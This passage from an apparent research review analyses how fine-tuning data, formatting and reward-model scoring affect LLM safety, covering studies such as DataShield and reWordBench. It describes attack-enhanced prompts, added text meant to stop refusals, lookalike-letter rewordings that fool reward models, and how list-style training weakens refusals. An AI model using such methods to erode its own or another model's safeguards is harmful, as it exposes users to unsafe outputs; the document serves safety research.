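| SkyworkLlama (8B) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.1 |
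| QRM (8B) | Earlier release of SkyworkLlama | 93.1 |
| URM (8B) | Earlier release of SkyworkLlama | 92.9 |
| Internlm2 (7B) | InternLM2-Chat-7B-SFT | 87.6 |

The five reward models are not independent. The developers of QRM and URM both started from the first release of Skywork's Llama model, added new components and trained it further. That release was trained on some preference data that overlapped with RewardBench and was only later removed, so the benchmark scores of QRM and URM may be somewhat inflated. SkyworkLlama and SkyworkGemma come from the same developer. Only Internlm2, which its developer trained on more than 2.4 million preference samples, has a clearly separate origin.

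Each of the five reward models scored the training items in MedicalInstruct. For each reward model, Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3 on the 4,000 highest-scoring items and, separately, on the 4,000 lowest-scoring items. This selection required ranking answers to different questions, and the usual training loss does not guarantee that a reward model can do that. For all five reward models, training on the high-scoring set produced a safer model than training on the low-scoring set. Li and colleagues report that training on the high-scoring sets did not significantly reduce Llama-3's safety. The safety of the resulting models varied with the reward model used.

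The agreement among the five reward models is weaker evidence than it looks because four of them are related to Skywork. If the two sets did equal damage and each comparison came down to chance, five independent models would all favour the high-scoring set one time in 32. If the four Skywork-related models behaved as one, there would be only two independent results, and both would favour that set one time in four. The true figure lies between these two. Results also vary between training runs, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show by how much.

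It is unclear what the reward models were responding to. The medical role cannot explain the difference between the two sets, because every item has the same instruction. Statements such as "as a language model" are unlikely to explain it either, because Li and colleagues classify MedicalInstruct as a dataset without them. That leaves the subject of the question and the length, layout and quality of the answer.

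The scores might predict safety only because both depend on answer length. A reward model might give a low score to a one-line definition and a high score to a full explanation, and training on thousands of short, direct answers might weaken refusals more than training on longer ones. If so, a developer could get the same benefit by sorting answers by word count. Li and colleagues report no comparison between sets of equal length, so their experiment cannot rule this out. They also measured only safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safer model was any better at medicine.

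### The missing random subset

The most important missing comparison is with a random set of 4,000 items. Without it, the gap between the high and low sets could mean that the high-scoring examples are unusually safe to train on, or that they are no safer than average and the low-scoring examples are unusually damaging. In the second case, a reward model would help a developer discard the worst examples but not choose the best.

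Comparing the high-scoring set with the full dataset cannot isolate the effect of the examples' content, because the high-scoring set is also much smaller. Li and colleagues trained on 64 examples at a time over three passes. That would give about 1,189 model updates with 25,357 training items, but only about 188 with 4,000, and the learning rate is still rising for the first 100. If they kept these settings for the subsets, Llama-3 had far less opportunity to change, whatever the examples contained.

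In *DataShield*, a study of filters for fine-tuning data, Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of data affects safety. They randomly removed either 10% or 80% of the training examples and fine-tuned four chat models on the rest. They then tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and grades of 4 and 5 counted as unsafe. The unsafe-response rate was between 40% and 56% lower with 80% of the data removed than with 10% removed. For Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, it fell from 60.8% to 33.1%.

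The high-scoring medical set is an even smaller share of its dataset, at 16% of the training items. Selecting the same number of items at random could therefore have produced much of the safety that Li and colleagues saw in models trained on the high-scoring sets. The high and low sets are the same size, so random selection cannot explain the difference between their results. That difference is the evidence that reward scores carry information about how training data affects a model.

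### How far the selections overlap

Even if all five reward models find safer data, they often choose different examples. Li and colleagues compared the sets chosen by each pair and report that about half the data differed. The models disagreed fairly evenly across the high and low ends of the ranking. SkyworkLlama, URM and QRM agreed with each other more than with the other two, as expected from their shared ancestry.

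These figures need a baseline. Suppose two people each pick 4,000 of the 25,357 training items at random. Each item in the first pick has a chance of 4,000/25,357, or 15.8%, of appearing in the second, so the expected overlap is

4,000 × 4,000 / 25,357 ≈ 631 items

If about half of each set matches, two reward models choose around 2,000 of the same items, roughly three times what chance would produce. For scores that follow a bell curve, that overlap would require a correlation of about 0.65 between the two models. Switching reward models would still replace about half of the training set.

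Li and colleagues infer that each policy model should have a perfect reward model, the one its developer used in its original training, and they recommend using it where possible. The evidence does not establish this. If several quite different selections all leave Llama-3 reasonably safe, there may be many acceptable subsets rather than a single correct one. They did not test a reward model that had been used to train Llama-3, so the recommendation remains a hypothesis.

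### One scoring model or several

Wu and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the scorer should match the model being trained. Their scorers are ordinary language models, not reward models, and their filters use a model's internal activity instead of asking it to rate an answer. But the developer faces the same practical problem of deciding which examples to remove before training.

One of the filters they tested, LARF, compares a model's internal representation of each example with its representations of refusals and of unsafe answers to harmful requests. They used it to remove 20% of Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. They tested it both with the model about to be fine-tuned scoring the examples and with a different model scoring them. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses on HEx-PHI after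 fine-tuning. The last column is for DataShield, their own method, which averages across three scoring models.

| Model fine-tuned | No filter | Random 20% removed | LARF, own scores | LARF, another model's scores | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5 | 61.8 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 27.2 | 15.3 | 19.3 | 7.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55.1 | 42.3 | 16.3 | 24.6 | 10.2 |
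| Gemma-3-12B | 31.2 | 22.7 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 5.5 |

Borrowed scores worked less well than a model's own, by about eight points for Phi-3-medium and Gemma-2-27B but by less than one point for Gemma-3-12B. This gives some support to matching the scorer to the model. But a close match is not essential, since DataShield worked best for all four models even though it used none of them for scoring.

The random column shows that dropping a random fifth of Dolly lowered Gemma-2-27B's rate by almost 13 points. Anyone who compared a filter only with the full dataset would have credited the filter with that improvement.

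The choice of scoring model also mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 with Mistral as the scorer for LARF, the unsafe-response rate rose by about three points for every model they fine-tuned. Because Mistral was consistently worse, a developer could discover this by testing a few scorers on one model, whereas detecting the uneven losses in the table would require testing each model.

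### How DataShield averages its scores

DataShield uses Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as scoring models. For each model, Wu and colleagues found the three layers that most influence refusals. They made the weights of one layer at a time slightly larger or smaller, then counted how many of 110 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as ways to "kill time", the model refused.

Each scoring model then processed 100 harmful requests with safe refusals and the same requests with unsafe answers. From the activity in the chosen layers, Wu and colleagues extracted 16 main directions for the safe examples and 16 for the unsafe ones. Each group of directions defines a subspace. For a new training example with internal representation h, the alignment with a subspace is

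φ(h, U) = ‖UUᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

U contains the 16 directions, and UUᵀh is the part of h that lies in their subspace. The alignment ranges from 0, when h is orthogonal to the subspace, to 1, when h lies in it. An example's risk under one scoring model is its alignment with the unsafe subspace minus its alignment with the safe one. DataShield averages each example's risk across the three scoring models and removes the 20% of examples with the highest averages.

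The cut-off for Dolly was a mean risk of 0.0428. An example that the three scoring models rate at 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01 has a mean of 0.04, so it stays in the dataset even though one rating is above the cut-off. An example that all three rate at 0.05 would be removed.

Ranking examples by the mean of the three risks worked best. Wu and colleagues also tried the lowest risk, so that an example counted as dangerous only if all the scoring models rated it so, and the highest, so that one scoring model was enough. For Phi-3-medium, the unsafe-response rate was 19.1% with the mean, 27.6% with the highest and 31.4% with the lowest, and the other three models showed the same order. With the lowest or highest risk, using several scoring models was hardly better than using LARF with one borrowed scoring model, and sometimes worse.

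It is harder to say how much of DataShield's advantage comes from averaging and how much from subspaces. Wu and colleagues compare the subspaces with a simpler score based on average representations, but their sample-filtering results for that score are identical to LARF's. The comparison may therefore change the number of scoring models as well as the method. Going from three scoring models to four lowered the average rate on HEx-PHI only slightly, from 13.38% to 13.08%.

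Scorers often chose different examples here too. When four language models each picked the riskiest 20% of a dataset, the average Jaccard overlap (shared examples divided by all examples in either set) was 0.51 on the Alpaca dataset and 0.42 on Dolly. Two sets therefore had about 68% of their examples in common on Alpaca and 59% on Dolly, compared with 20% for random picks. This overlap is about three times the level of chance, much like the overlap between the reward models, though Wu and colleagues call it low.

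On Dolly, the lists differed by type of task. Mistral's contained more information extraction, Gemma 2's more summarisation, and Llama3's and Qwen2.5's more general questions and brainstorming. A developer who relied on one scorer would remove more of one kind of task, and the fine-tuned model might get worse at that task. Filtering with DataShield reduced general performance only slightly. Averaged over the models and both datasets, GPT-4o preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's 67.7% of the time, against 68.1% without filtering.

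Some of the examples that DataShield rated high-risk were short, direct lists, such as signs that a partner is cheating. Examples it rated low-risk included one answer explaining that a computer model does not dream and another declining to give a personal opinion. *Follow the Gradient* also names direct responses as a possible source of damage. Both observations fit Li and colleagues' finding that deleting statements such as "as a language model" made Llama-3 much less safe. If a reward model penalised such disclaimers as unhelpful, filtering by its scores could remove the examples that protect the policy model. Tests on MedicalInstruct could not show this problem, because the dataset has no such statements.

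DataShield's results show how much a filter's value can change with the dataset. On Dolly, Phi-3-medium's unsafe-response rate was 69% lower after DataShield filtering than after random removal. On CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, the reduction was only 28%, from 48.2% to 34.8%. On MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, there was little harm to prevent, since the rate after random removal was only 2.7%. The medical result from Li and colleagues may likewise overstate or understate how well reward models filter other datasets, and only tests on other datasets would show which.

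Averaging scores across reward models might make them more dependable filters too. Each model scores on its own scale, so a developer would first have to convert the scores to ranks or to a common scale. Otherwise, the average would mostly follow the models whose scores vary most.

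## How reward models score original and reformatted answers

Reward models are trained on a task that is more like choosing between two answers to the same question than filtering a dataset. Li and colleagues tested how well they make this choice, using the same three policy models and five reward models. They rewrote the answers in all four of their datasets, fine-tuned the policy models on the original and rewritten versions, and checked whether the reward models gave higher scores to the version that produced the safer policy model.

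Reward models' scores often did not match the safety of the answers. Li and colleagues conclude that open reward models cannot pick out the answers people prefer, but some possible reasons for the mismatch are not faults in the reward models.

### Turning answers into lists and back

CRAFTSG, the Singapore dataset, had done little damage to any policy model. Its answers follow a strict layout in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. Li and colleagues suspected that this layout had limited the damage, so they applied it to the other three datasets and removed it from CRAFTSG.

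The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrote the answers. It was instructed to keep the meaning and copy the format of three sample answers from CRAFTSG, which mostly consisted of a short introduction followed by numbered points with bold labels. For CRAFTSG's own answers, it was given plain medical texts from MedicalInstruct as samples and instructed to avoid bullet points and Markdown and to write a single paragraph where possible.

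The rewriting model received only the answer, not the question. It made obvious errors in 1% to 3% of cases, usually by repeating the samples. This happened when the original answer was a single number or letter, and often when a CRAFTSG answer contained a disclaimer about lacking recent information. Li and colleagues searched for distinctive words from the samples, such as "Botox", and reran those cases with the question included. The repairs changed Llama-3's unsafe-response rates by less than three percentage points.

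Other errors remained in the rewrites. One programming task asks for a list comprehension, a one-line Python expression, that squares six numbers. The original answer gives that expression, but the rewrite instead works out the six squares by hand and reports them. Li and colleagues assume that such errors are rare but give no count, and they admit that the errors are hard to detect.

Many rewrites also changed the length, wording and content of the answers, so the original and rewritten datasets differ in more than layout. A one-sentence answer about a type of lung cancer became a short article with a heading, a statistic on how common the disease is and remarks on which subtypes have a better outlook. A short Python function for adding up numbers gained a description of its inputs and outputs and a check for the wrong kind of input, but no list.

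### Safer models from rewritten data

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses after training on the original answers and then on the rewritten ones. "Attack" stands for the attack-enhanced questions.

| Training data | Llama-3, plain | Llama-3, attack | Mistral, plain | Mistral, attack | Qwen2, plain | Qwen2, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 93.8 | 4.1 | 86.5 |
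| MedicalInstruct | 15.3 → 4.5 | 95.8 → 70.3 | 41.2 → 37.7 | 98.0 → 87.6 | 11.1 → 6.3 | 88.1 → 76.5 |
| PythonCodeInstruct | 4.3 → 2.7 | 73.4 → 36.7 | 29.8 → 21.3 | 99.2 → 94.4 | 3.2 → 5.7 | 90.8 → 83.7 |
| OpenPlatypus | 3.7 → 1.5 | 57.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 12.2 | 98.2 → 91.4 | 5.6 → 5.3 | 87.8 → 64.8 |
| CRAFTSG (lists removed) | 4.1 → 3.1 | 29.0 → 33.5 | 21.7 → 24.0 | 92.8 → 91.6 | 4.4 → 4.3 | 79.3 → 75.0 |

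The rate of unsafe answers fell in 17 of 18 comparisons for the three reformatted datasets. The exception was Qwen2 after fine-tuning on the programming data, where unsafe answers to plain questions rose from about 161 to 286 out of 5,000. Under attack, Llama-3 was as safe after fine-tuning on the reformatted programming data as it had been before any fine-tuning, and slightly safer after fine-tuning on the reformatted OpenPlatypus data.

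Rewriting did not always restore the models' original safety. After fine-tuning on the medical data, Llama-3 still answered unsafely under attack at nearly twice the untuned model's rate. Mistral still answered 37.7% of plain harmful questions unsafely, compared with 16.0% before fine-tuning.

In the CRAFTSG row, removing the lists raised the rate in only two of six comparisons and lowered it in the other four. This does not fit the idea that layout was protecting the models, so something else in the dataset must have been protecting them.

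### Disclaimers and assigned roles

Li and colleagues credit statements such as "as an AI". Deleting them from the plain-paragraph version had made Llama-3 far less safe, and the other two models less safe to a smaller degree. Mistral's rate on plain questions rose from 24.0% to 38.0%, and Qwen2's rate under attack rose from 75.0% to 83.2%.

They call this reminder of what the model is "identity calibration". The search terms they used to find the statements also included "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I am unable", which supports the simpler explanation that the models got practice at refusing. About 15% of CRAFTSG's answers contained such statements, which gave the policy models some 3,800 examples to practise on.

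Much less practice than that can be enough. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni et al., 2025) fine-tuned three chat models on 10,000 ordinary examples in a single style, such as lists or poems. Adding 50 safety examples in the same style kept the models' unsafe-response rates from rising. Models learn less from an apology for having no recent news than from a refusal to explain a weapon, but CRAFTSG had thirty times the share of such examples, so it seems unnecessary to suppose that the models also needed to be reminded of what they are.

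Li and colleagues deleted the disclaimers only from the plain version, because they were easier to find there. They did not train a model on CRAFTSG with its lists intact and its disclaimers removed, so their results don't show whether the layout alone could protect Llama-3.

Assigned roles had less consistent effects. When Li and colleagues added the sentence "you are a tourist guide in Singapore" to CRAFTSG's instructions, little changed with the disclaimers in place. Without them, the sentence raised Llama-3's rate on plain questions from 39.3% to 64.2% but lowered Mistral's from 38.0% to 32.8%. In the rewritten medical data, dropping the role of "medical professional" cut Llama-3's rate under attack from 70.3% to 45.7% but barely changed the other two models' rates.

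Role-play can weaken safety, according to separate evidence from *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), which reports on 95 models, each fine-tuned to play a particular role. Their average safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 98.5 to 74.8, and the risk varied with the character's traits. However, training a model to play a character is a much bigger change than adding a job title to its instructions.

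### Do list layouts protect safety?

Li and colleagues advise developers to format training answers as structured lists, but an earlier study found that doing so made a model less safe. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then reformatted the same answers as lists, for instance by adding "1." at the beginning, and repeated the training. The share of harmful requests that the model fully answered rose from 13.0% with the original answers to 55.5% with the lists, averaged over five runs.

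This tests layout more directly than the experiment by Li and colleagues, because the answers were changed much less. Other results from He and colleagues are consistent with this. Training on 100 examples that were already lists gave a rate of 39.4%, and training on 100 maths questions gave 56.3%. He and colleagues also searched Alpaca for the harmless examples that most resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representation, and the top-ranked examples were all lists.

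They suggest two connected reasons. Training on lists changes the model's weights in a direction slightly closer to that of training on harmful examples than training on random data does. The change may also come from the first few words of an answer, where safety training may have most of its effect. A model that has learned to start every answer with "1." may skip the usual "I'm sorry, but" and continue the list.

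Xiao and colleagues found a similar effect in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 Alpaca instructions in several styles, such as "Create a list to ..." and "Write a poem to ...", with answers by GPT-4o. Every version weakened the model's safety. The list versions weakened it most overall, including on harmful requests in other styles, and the mixed-style version weakened it least. Safety fell most when the harmful request matched the style of the training data, so a model trained on lists was especially likely to comply with a request for a list of something dangerous.

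For the results in the table, Li and colleagues did not report separate rates for harmful requests that ask for a list, so their safer models could still be weak on those requests.

The effect varies by model. With 10,000 list-style examples, the unsafe-response rate on list-style requests rose by 28.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1 and 26.9 for the small Qwen2.5-3B, but by only 7.5 for Gemma-3-12B.

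The same layout appears to protect models in one study and harm them in two others, but the training differed in many ways. Li and colleagues used more than 17,000 examples from each dataset, while He and colleagues used only 100. Xiao and colleagues updated all the model's weights, whereas Li and colleagues trained only small added matrices. Updating all the weights can do severe damage with very little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, doing so with 100 Alpaca examples raised a Llama 3 chat model's unsafe-response rate to 75.4%.

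Which model wrote the answers may matter more. In the two studies where lists did harm, the text came from other companies' models. In the study where lists helped, it came from Llama-3.1, which is closely related to the Llama-3 model that gained so much from it. Fine-tuning a model on text similar to what it would write should change its weights less, and so disturb less of its safety training.

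Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, without asking for any particular layout. They showed Llama-2-7B-Chat each question with its original answer, told it to write its own response using that answer as a guide, and then fine-tuned it on those responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests, each with an attack added, that the model answered without refusal wording. The rate was 11.2% before fine-tuning.

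| Dataset | Original answers | The model's own rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.3 | 13.9 |
| Dolly | 73.5 | 27.3 |
| LIMA | 41.9 | 21.9 |
| OpenHermes | 38.5 | 12.5 |

These gains are as large as those Li and colleagues credit to layout, and they show that a developer can get most of the benefit without asking for lists. Layout could still play a part, because a chat model left to write in its own way may well produce lists. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related result for reasoning ability, which dropped less when more of the training data had been rewritten to be closer to the model's own output.

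Li and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, citing validation loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts answers it has not trained on. After rewriting, Llama-3's loss fell from 1.31 to 0.58 on the medical data and from 0.49 to 0.22 on the programming data. On CRAFTSG, where rewriting removed the lists, it rose from 0.99 to 1.17. Llama-3.1 wrote that version too, so text from a related model isn't necessarily easier for Llama-3 to predict. In this case Llama-3.1 was imitating medical articles, which is not how it normally answers.

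The loss does not fully explain the differences in safety. Deleting the disclaimers from CRAFTSG barely changed the loss (1.17 to 1.19), yet Llama-3's unsafe-response rate on plain questions went up more than tenfold. The original programming answers were also much easier to predict than the original CRAFTSG answers, but they reduced safety far more under attack.

The evidence so far suggests that lists help only when the policy model already uses them. Adding list markers to answers it didn't write can be harmful, and developers who follow the advice to use Markdown should test the fine-tuned model with harmful requests that ask for lists. Answers rewritten by the policy model seem a safer choice than answers in any fixed format.

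### Scores for the two versions

Li and colleagues used each reward model to score the original and rewritten versions of every answer. They reasoned that a reliable reward model should score the rewrites higher than the originals in the three datasets where rewriting gave safer models, and about the same in CRAFTSG.

They report the share of answers whose score went up or down and the average size of each kind of change. The average change over a whole dataset follows from these. On the programming data, URM raised 8.39% of scores by an average of 1.42 points and lowered 91.59% by an average of 6.33, so its overall change was

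0.0839 × 1.42 - 0.9159 × 6.33 ≈ -5.7

Each cell below gives the percentage of rewrites that scored lower than the original, then the average change in score. The average changes can be compared only within a row.

| Reward model | CRAFTSG (lists removed) | MedicalInstruct | PythonCodeInstruct | OpenPlatypus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | 69%, -0.93 | 59%, -0.54 | 81%, -2.00 | 51%, -0.16 |
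| SkyworkLlama | 81%, -6.07 | 62%, -2.47 | 61%, -4.04 | 40%, +3.99 |
| URM | 72%, -0.87 | 86%, -3.32 | 92%, -5.68 | 62%, -1.65 |
| QRM | 76%, -3.91 | 78%, -6.57 | 88%, -17.27 | 45%, -0.98 |
| Internlm2 | 98%, -0.90 | 8%, +1.24 | 3%, +2.16 | 50%, -0.08 |

On the medical and programming data, four of the five reward models scored most reformatted answers lower than the originals, although Llama-3 was safer after training on the reformatted answers. A developer who used URM to choose between the two versions of each programming answer would keep the original about 92% of the time. Llama-3 trained on the original programming answers gave unsafe answers to 73.4% of questions under attack.

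Li and colleagues call Internlm2's results the most reasonable. It raised more than 90% of the scores on the medical and programming data, but it failed their test on the other two datasets. It lowered 98% of the CRAFTSG scores even though the models' safety had hardly changed. On OpenPlatypus, it raised about as many scores as it lowered, although rewriting had cut Mistral's rate on plain questions from 46.7% to 12.2%.

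They also suggest that the other four reward models have overfitted to RewardBench, since Internlm2 had the lowest score on that benchmark. They present this as an assumption for others to check. Four of the five models are linked to Skywork, so the comparison is effectively between one family of reward models and one other model, which is too little evidence to judge a benchmark.

### What the low scores could mean

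Nobody asked people to compare the original and reformatted answers, so the claim that reward models fail to identify the ones people prefer has not been tested directly. Li and colleagues instead cite a public leaderboard of chatbots as evidence that users like detailed lists in Markdown. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this, finding that the winning answers in nearly 50,000 votes by chatbot users had more lists and bold text. The winning answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160 for the losing answers. But the two answers in each vote came from different models and differed in quality, so the votes don't show whether people would prefer a rewrite by Llama-3.1 to the original.

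The safety results cannot replace human preferences either. They measure the effects of training, which preference labels do not record, but they do not show whether an individual answer is good. Rewriting a dataset can make the trained model safer even if some rewrites are worse than the originals. For example, one rewrite answered a programming task with six numbers instead of code, and all five reward models correctly scored it lower than the original.

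It is possible to design a score that predicts the effects of training. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples that their DataShield method rated least risky, the models became even safer. Unlike reward models, DataShield uses known refusals and unsafe answers as a reference.

The rewriting itself may have lowered the quality of the answers, which would explain why four of the reward models lowered most scores both when lists were added to the medical data and when lists were removed from CRAFTSG. A model that only penalized lists should have raised its scores for the plain version of CRAFTSG. Several of the published rewrites are visibly worse than the originals. One CRAFTSG rewrite turns a description of a lion dance into a long chain of clauses joined by commas. An OpenPlatypus rewrite about choosing a team of six from 14 students omits the explanation that order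 does not matter and opens by multiplying out 14 factorial. All five reward models gave both rewrites lower scores than the originals.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of the list layout from the effect of rewriting. Let L be the points a reward model gives for the list layout, and R the points an answer loses when it is rewritten. Adding lists changes the score by L - R, and removing them changes it by -L - R. The medical data and CRAFTSG suit this calculation well because the sample answers in each came from the other. For SkyworkLlama, L - R = -2.47 and -L - R = -6.07, so R = 4.27 and L = 1.80.

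| Reward model | Value of list layout (L) | Loss from rewriting (R) |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | +0.20 | 0.73 |
| SkyworkLlama | +1.80 | 4.27 |
| URM | -1.23 | 2.10 |
| QRM | -1.33 | 5.24 |
| Internlm2 | +1.07 | -0.17 |

On these figures, both Skywork models raise scores somewhat for lists but lower them more for rewriting, while URM and QRM lower scores for both. The calculation assumes that layout and rewriting each change scores by the same amount in both datasets, which is doubtful because the rewriting model added facts to some medical answers. Still, it shows that a reward model can score most list-style rewrites below the originals without penalising the list format itself.

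The OpenPlatypus results show that the assumption is only roughly true. SkyworkLlama gave 59% of the answers a higher score after reformatting, and QRM did so for 54%, perhaps because some of the original answers were a single number or letter and any explanation improved them.

Internlm2's pattern could come from a general bias toward lists, which many reward models have. Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one was laid out as a list, and counted how often each model rated the list higher. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. A pairwise preference model built on Llama-3 rated the list higher in 93.5% of cases, OffsetBias-RM in 84% and FsfairX in 68.5%, but ArmoRM in only 50.5%.

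A reward model can acquire such a bias from a small share of its training data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on about 71,600 preference pairs with no lists in them, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs that favoured lists (0.14% of the original number) raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. They did not test Internlm2, but a small share of its training pairs could have had the same effect.

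A preference for lists cannot fully explain Internlm2's scores, because its score for the Python function that adds up numbers rose from 0.6 to 3.9 after a rewrite that contained no list. It may give higher scores to longer and more detailed answers in general. Either preference could make its scores match the safety results on two datasets without measuring safety at all. If Li and colleagues had used data like that of He and colleagues, where lists made the model less safe, the same preference would have made Internlm2 look like the least reliable of the five.

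### A rewrite that keeps the layout

One extra version of each dataset would separate these explanations. The same language model would see the question and rewrite each answer without changing its layout. Suppose a reward model gives an original answer 10, this control version 6 and the list version 7. The list version scores three points below the original, but the rewriting took away four points and the list layout added one.

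Fine-tuning Llama-3 separately on each of the three versions would show whether the lists made it safer. If the control version made it about as safe as the list version did, the gain came from the wording of the rewrites rather than the lists. People would also need to compare a sample of the answers, because only human judgments can show whether the reward models got human preferences wrong.

*SteerRM* (2026) describes a way to find and suppress the internal features of a reward model that respond to formatting. The method reduced format bias in six reward models, and their accuracy held steady on pairs of answers with the same formatting. Applying it to the Skywork models would partly test whether formatting or content lowers the scores of the rewritten answers, without requiring new rewrites. If one of the models still scored the rewritten answers lower, the content would probably be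 the reason.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer reward models. The closest evidence comes from RM-Bench, a test in which the better and worse answers can differ in style. *BiasReducer* (2026) explains that in the test's hard setting, the better answer always has the plainer style. The percentages below are from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and random guessing would score 50%.

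| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkGemma | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| SkyworkLlama | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

SkyworkGemma scored below chance in the hard setting, meaning that it usually chose the worse answer when that answer had the richer style. Adding headings and bold labels should therefore have raised the scores it gave. Instead, it scored the reformatted answer lower than the original in 59% of medical cases and 81% of programming cases, which makes it more likely that changes to the content during rewriting lowered the scores.

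*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces newer models whose scores are much harder to skew with style. These scores would probably better indicate whether a rewrite had lost quality. But the models were still trained on preferences between answers, so there is no particular reason to expect their scores to predict which version makes the safer training data.

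## What happens when wording changes but meaning does not

When a rewritten answer scores lower than the original, as many did for Li and colleagues, the cause could be the new wording or a real loss of quality. A cleaner test makes the same change to both answers in a preference pair and checks that the reward model still ranks them in the same order. A reward model is robust to a change if its rankings survive it. For a prompt x, a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, with a prime marking the changed text, the condition is:

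RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l) exactly when RM(x′, y_w′) > RM(x′, y_l′)

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 8 and 5, and putting quotation marks around both lowers each score by 4 points. The new scores, 4 and 1, keep the same order, so there is no need to decide whether 4 points is a fair penalty for odd punctuation. If the new scores were 2 and 3, the reward model would be wrong whatever the fair penalty was, because adding quotation marks to both answers doesn't make the second better than the first.

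The test relies on the assumption that the change affects both answers equally, which is safer for quotation marks than for paraphrases. It also does not detect shifts that move both scores together, which matter to a developer who filters data with a fixed threshold. Researchers often report only the fall in ranking accuracy, which can hide reversals. If a change makes ten correct rankings wrong and ten wrong ones correct, accuracy stays the same even though 20 rankings flipped.

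### Twenty-eight changes to RewardBench

Wu and colleagues at Meta and MIT built reWordBench by altering the items in RewardBench in 28 ways. Nine are controlled changes made with templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation or a random web link at the end. Ten are naturalistic, including typos, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine each target a single subject, for example by shortening the variable names in Python code.

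They tested ten of the highest-ranked open models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven give each answer a score, and three are language models that read both answers and pick one. The seven include a larger relative of Internlm2 and four models that Li and colleagues also used: SkyworkGemma, SkyworkLlama, URM and QRM.

Accuracy often fell sharply when the wording changed. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the correct answer always has its result in a box and the wrong one always has it under a heading. Swapping these two formats lowered SkyworkLlama's accuracy from 95% to 73%, so it had partly learned the format instead of the mathematics. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so a leaderboard's order may not hold for slightly different text.

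On chat and safety items combined, paraphrasing lowered SkyworkLlama's accuracy from 91% to 75%, while neighbouring-key typos lowered it only to 87%. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a human reader would hardly notice, lowered it from 90% to 59%.

Four of the changes concern only safety and add text to the prompt that is meant to keep a model from refusing. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the original prompts and its highest and lowest accuracy across the four altered versions.

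| Model | Original prompts | Highest of four | Lowest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (3B) | 91 | 96 | 89 |
| GRM (8B) | 89 | 58 | 39 |
| SkyworkLlama (8B) | 91 | 95 | 87 |
| URM (8B) | 87 | 93 | 75 |
| QRM (8B) | 82 | 97 | 75 |
| Internlm2 (20B) | 87 | 88 | 32 |
| SkyworkGemma (27B) | 93 | 86 | 79 |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 91 | 96 | 90 |
| Skywork-Critic (70B) | 92 | 98 | 89 |
| Self-taught evaluator (70B) | 91 | 67 | 8 |

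The ten models score within 11 points of each other on the original prompts, but their lowest scores on the reworded prompts range from 8% to 90%. The Self-taught evaluator fell to 8%, meaning it picked the harmful answer almost every time. Larger models were not always more robust, since the 3B version of GRM stayed accurate and the 8B version did not. Internlm2 kept its accuracy under two of the four rewordings and fell below chance under the other two, so a developer who tested only one rewording could easily have missed the problem.

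Several models became more accurate, perhaps because the added text made the bad intent more obvious. However, these items leave out XSTest's harmless questions, so a model that favoured refusals more strongly would also have improved. The results do not show whether the same models would reject good answers to unusually worded harmless requests.

### A penalty for inconsistent scores

To look for a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, whose human ratings do not cover harm. The standard version, trained by regression on those ratings, ranked 84.6% of the original safety pairs correctly and 75.3% of the transformed ones. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 11.8 percentage points on safety, compared with 5.0 on ordinary chat and 4.9 on reasoning.

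The remedy adds a second term to the loss. First, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases every answer in the training data. The reward model then scores both the original answer y and its paraphrase y′, and training minimises

(RM(x, y) - s)² + α (RM(x, y) - RM(x, y′))²

where s is the human rating and α sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues used α = 10. Suppose an answer has a rating of 3, and the reward model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.7. The first term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so the loss is 2.54. If both versions scored 2.8, the answer's score would be just as far from the rating, but the loss would be only 0.04.

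A simpler alternative, data augmentation, treats each paraphrase as an extra training example with the same rating as the original. The table shows the safety results for all three models, with accuracy in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Training | Original items | Transformed items | Average drop | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
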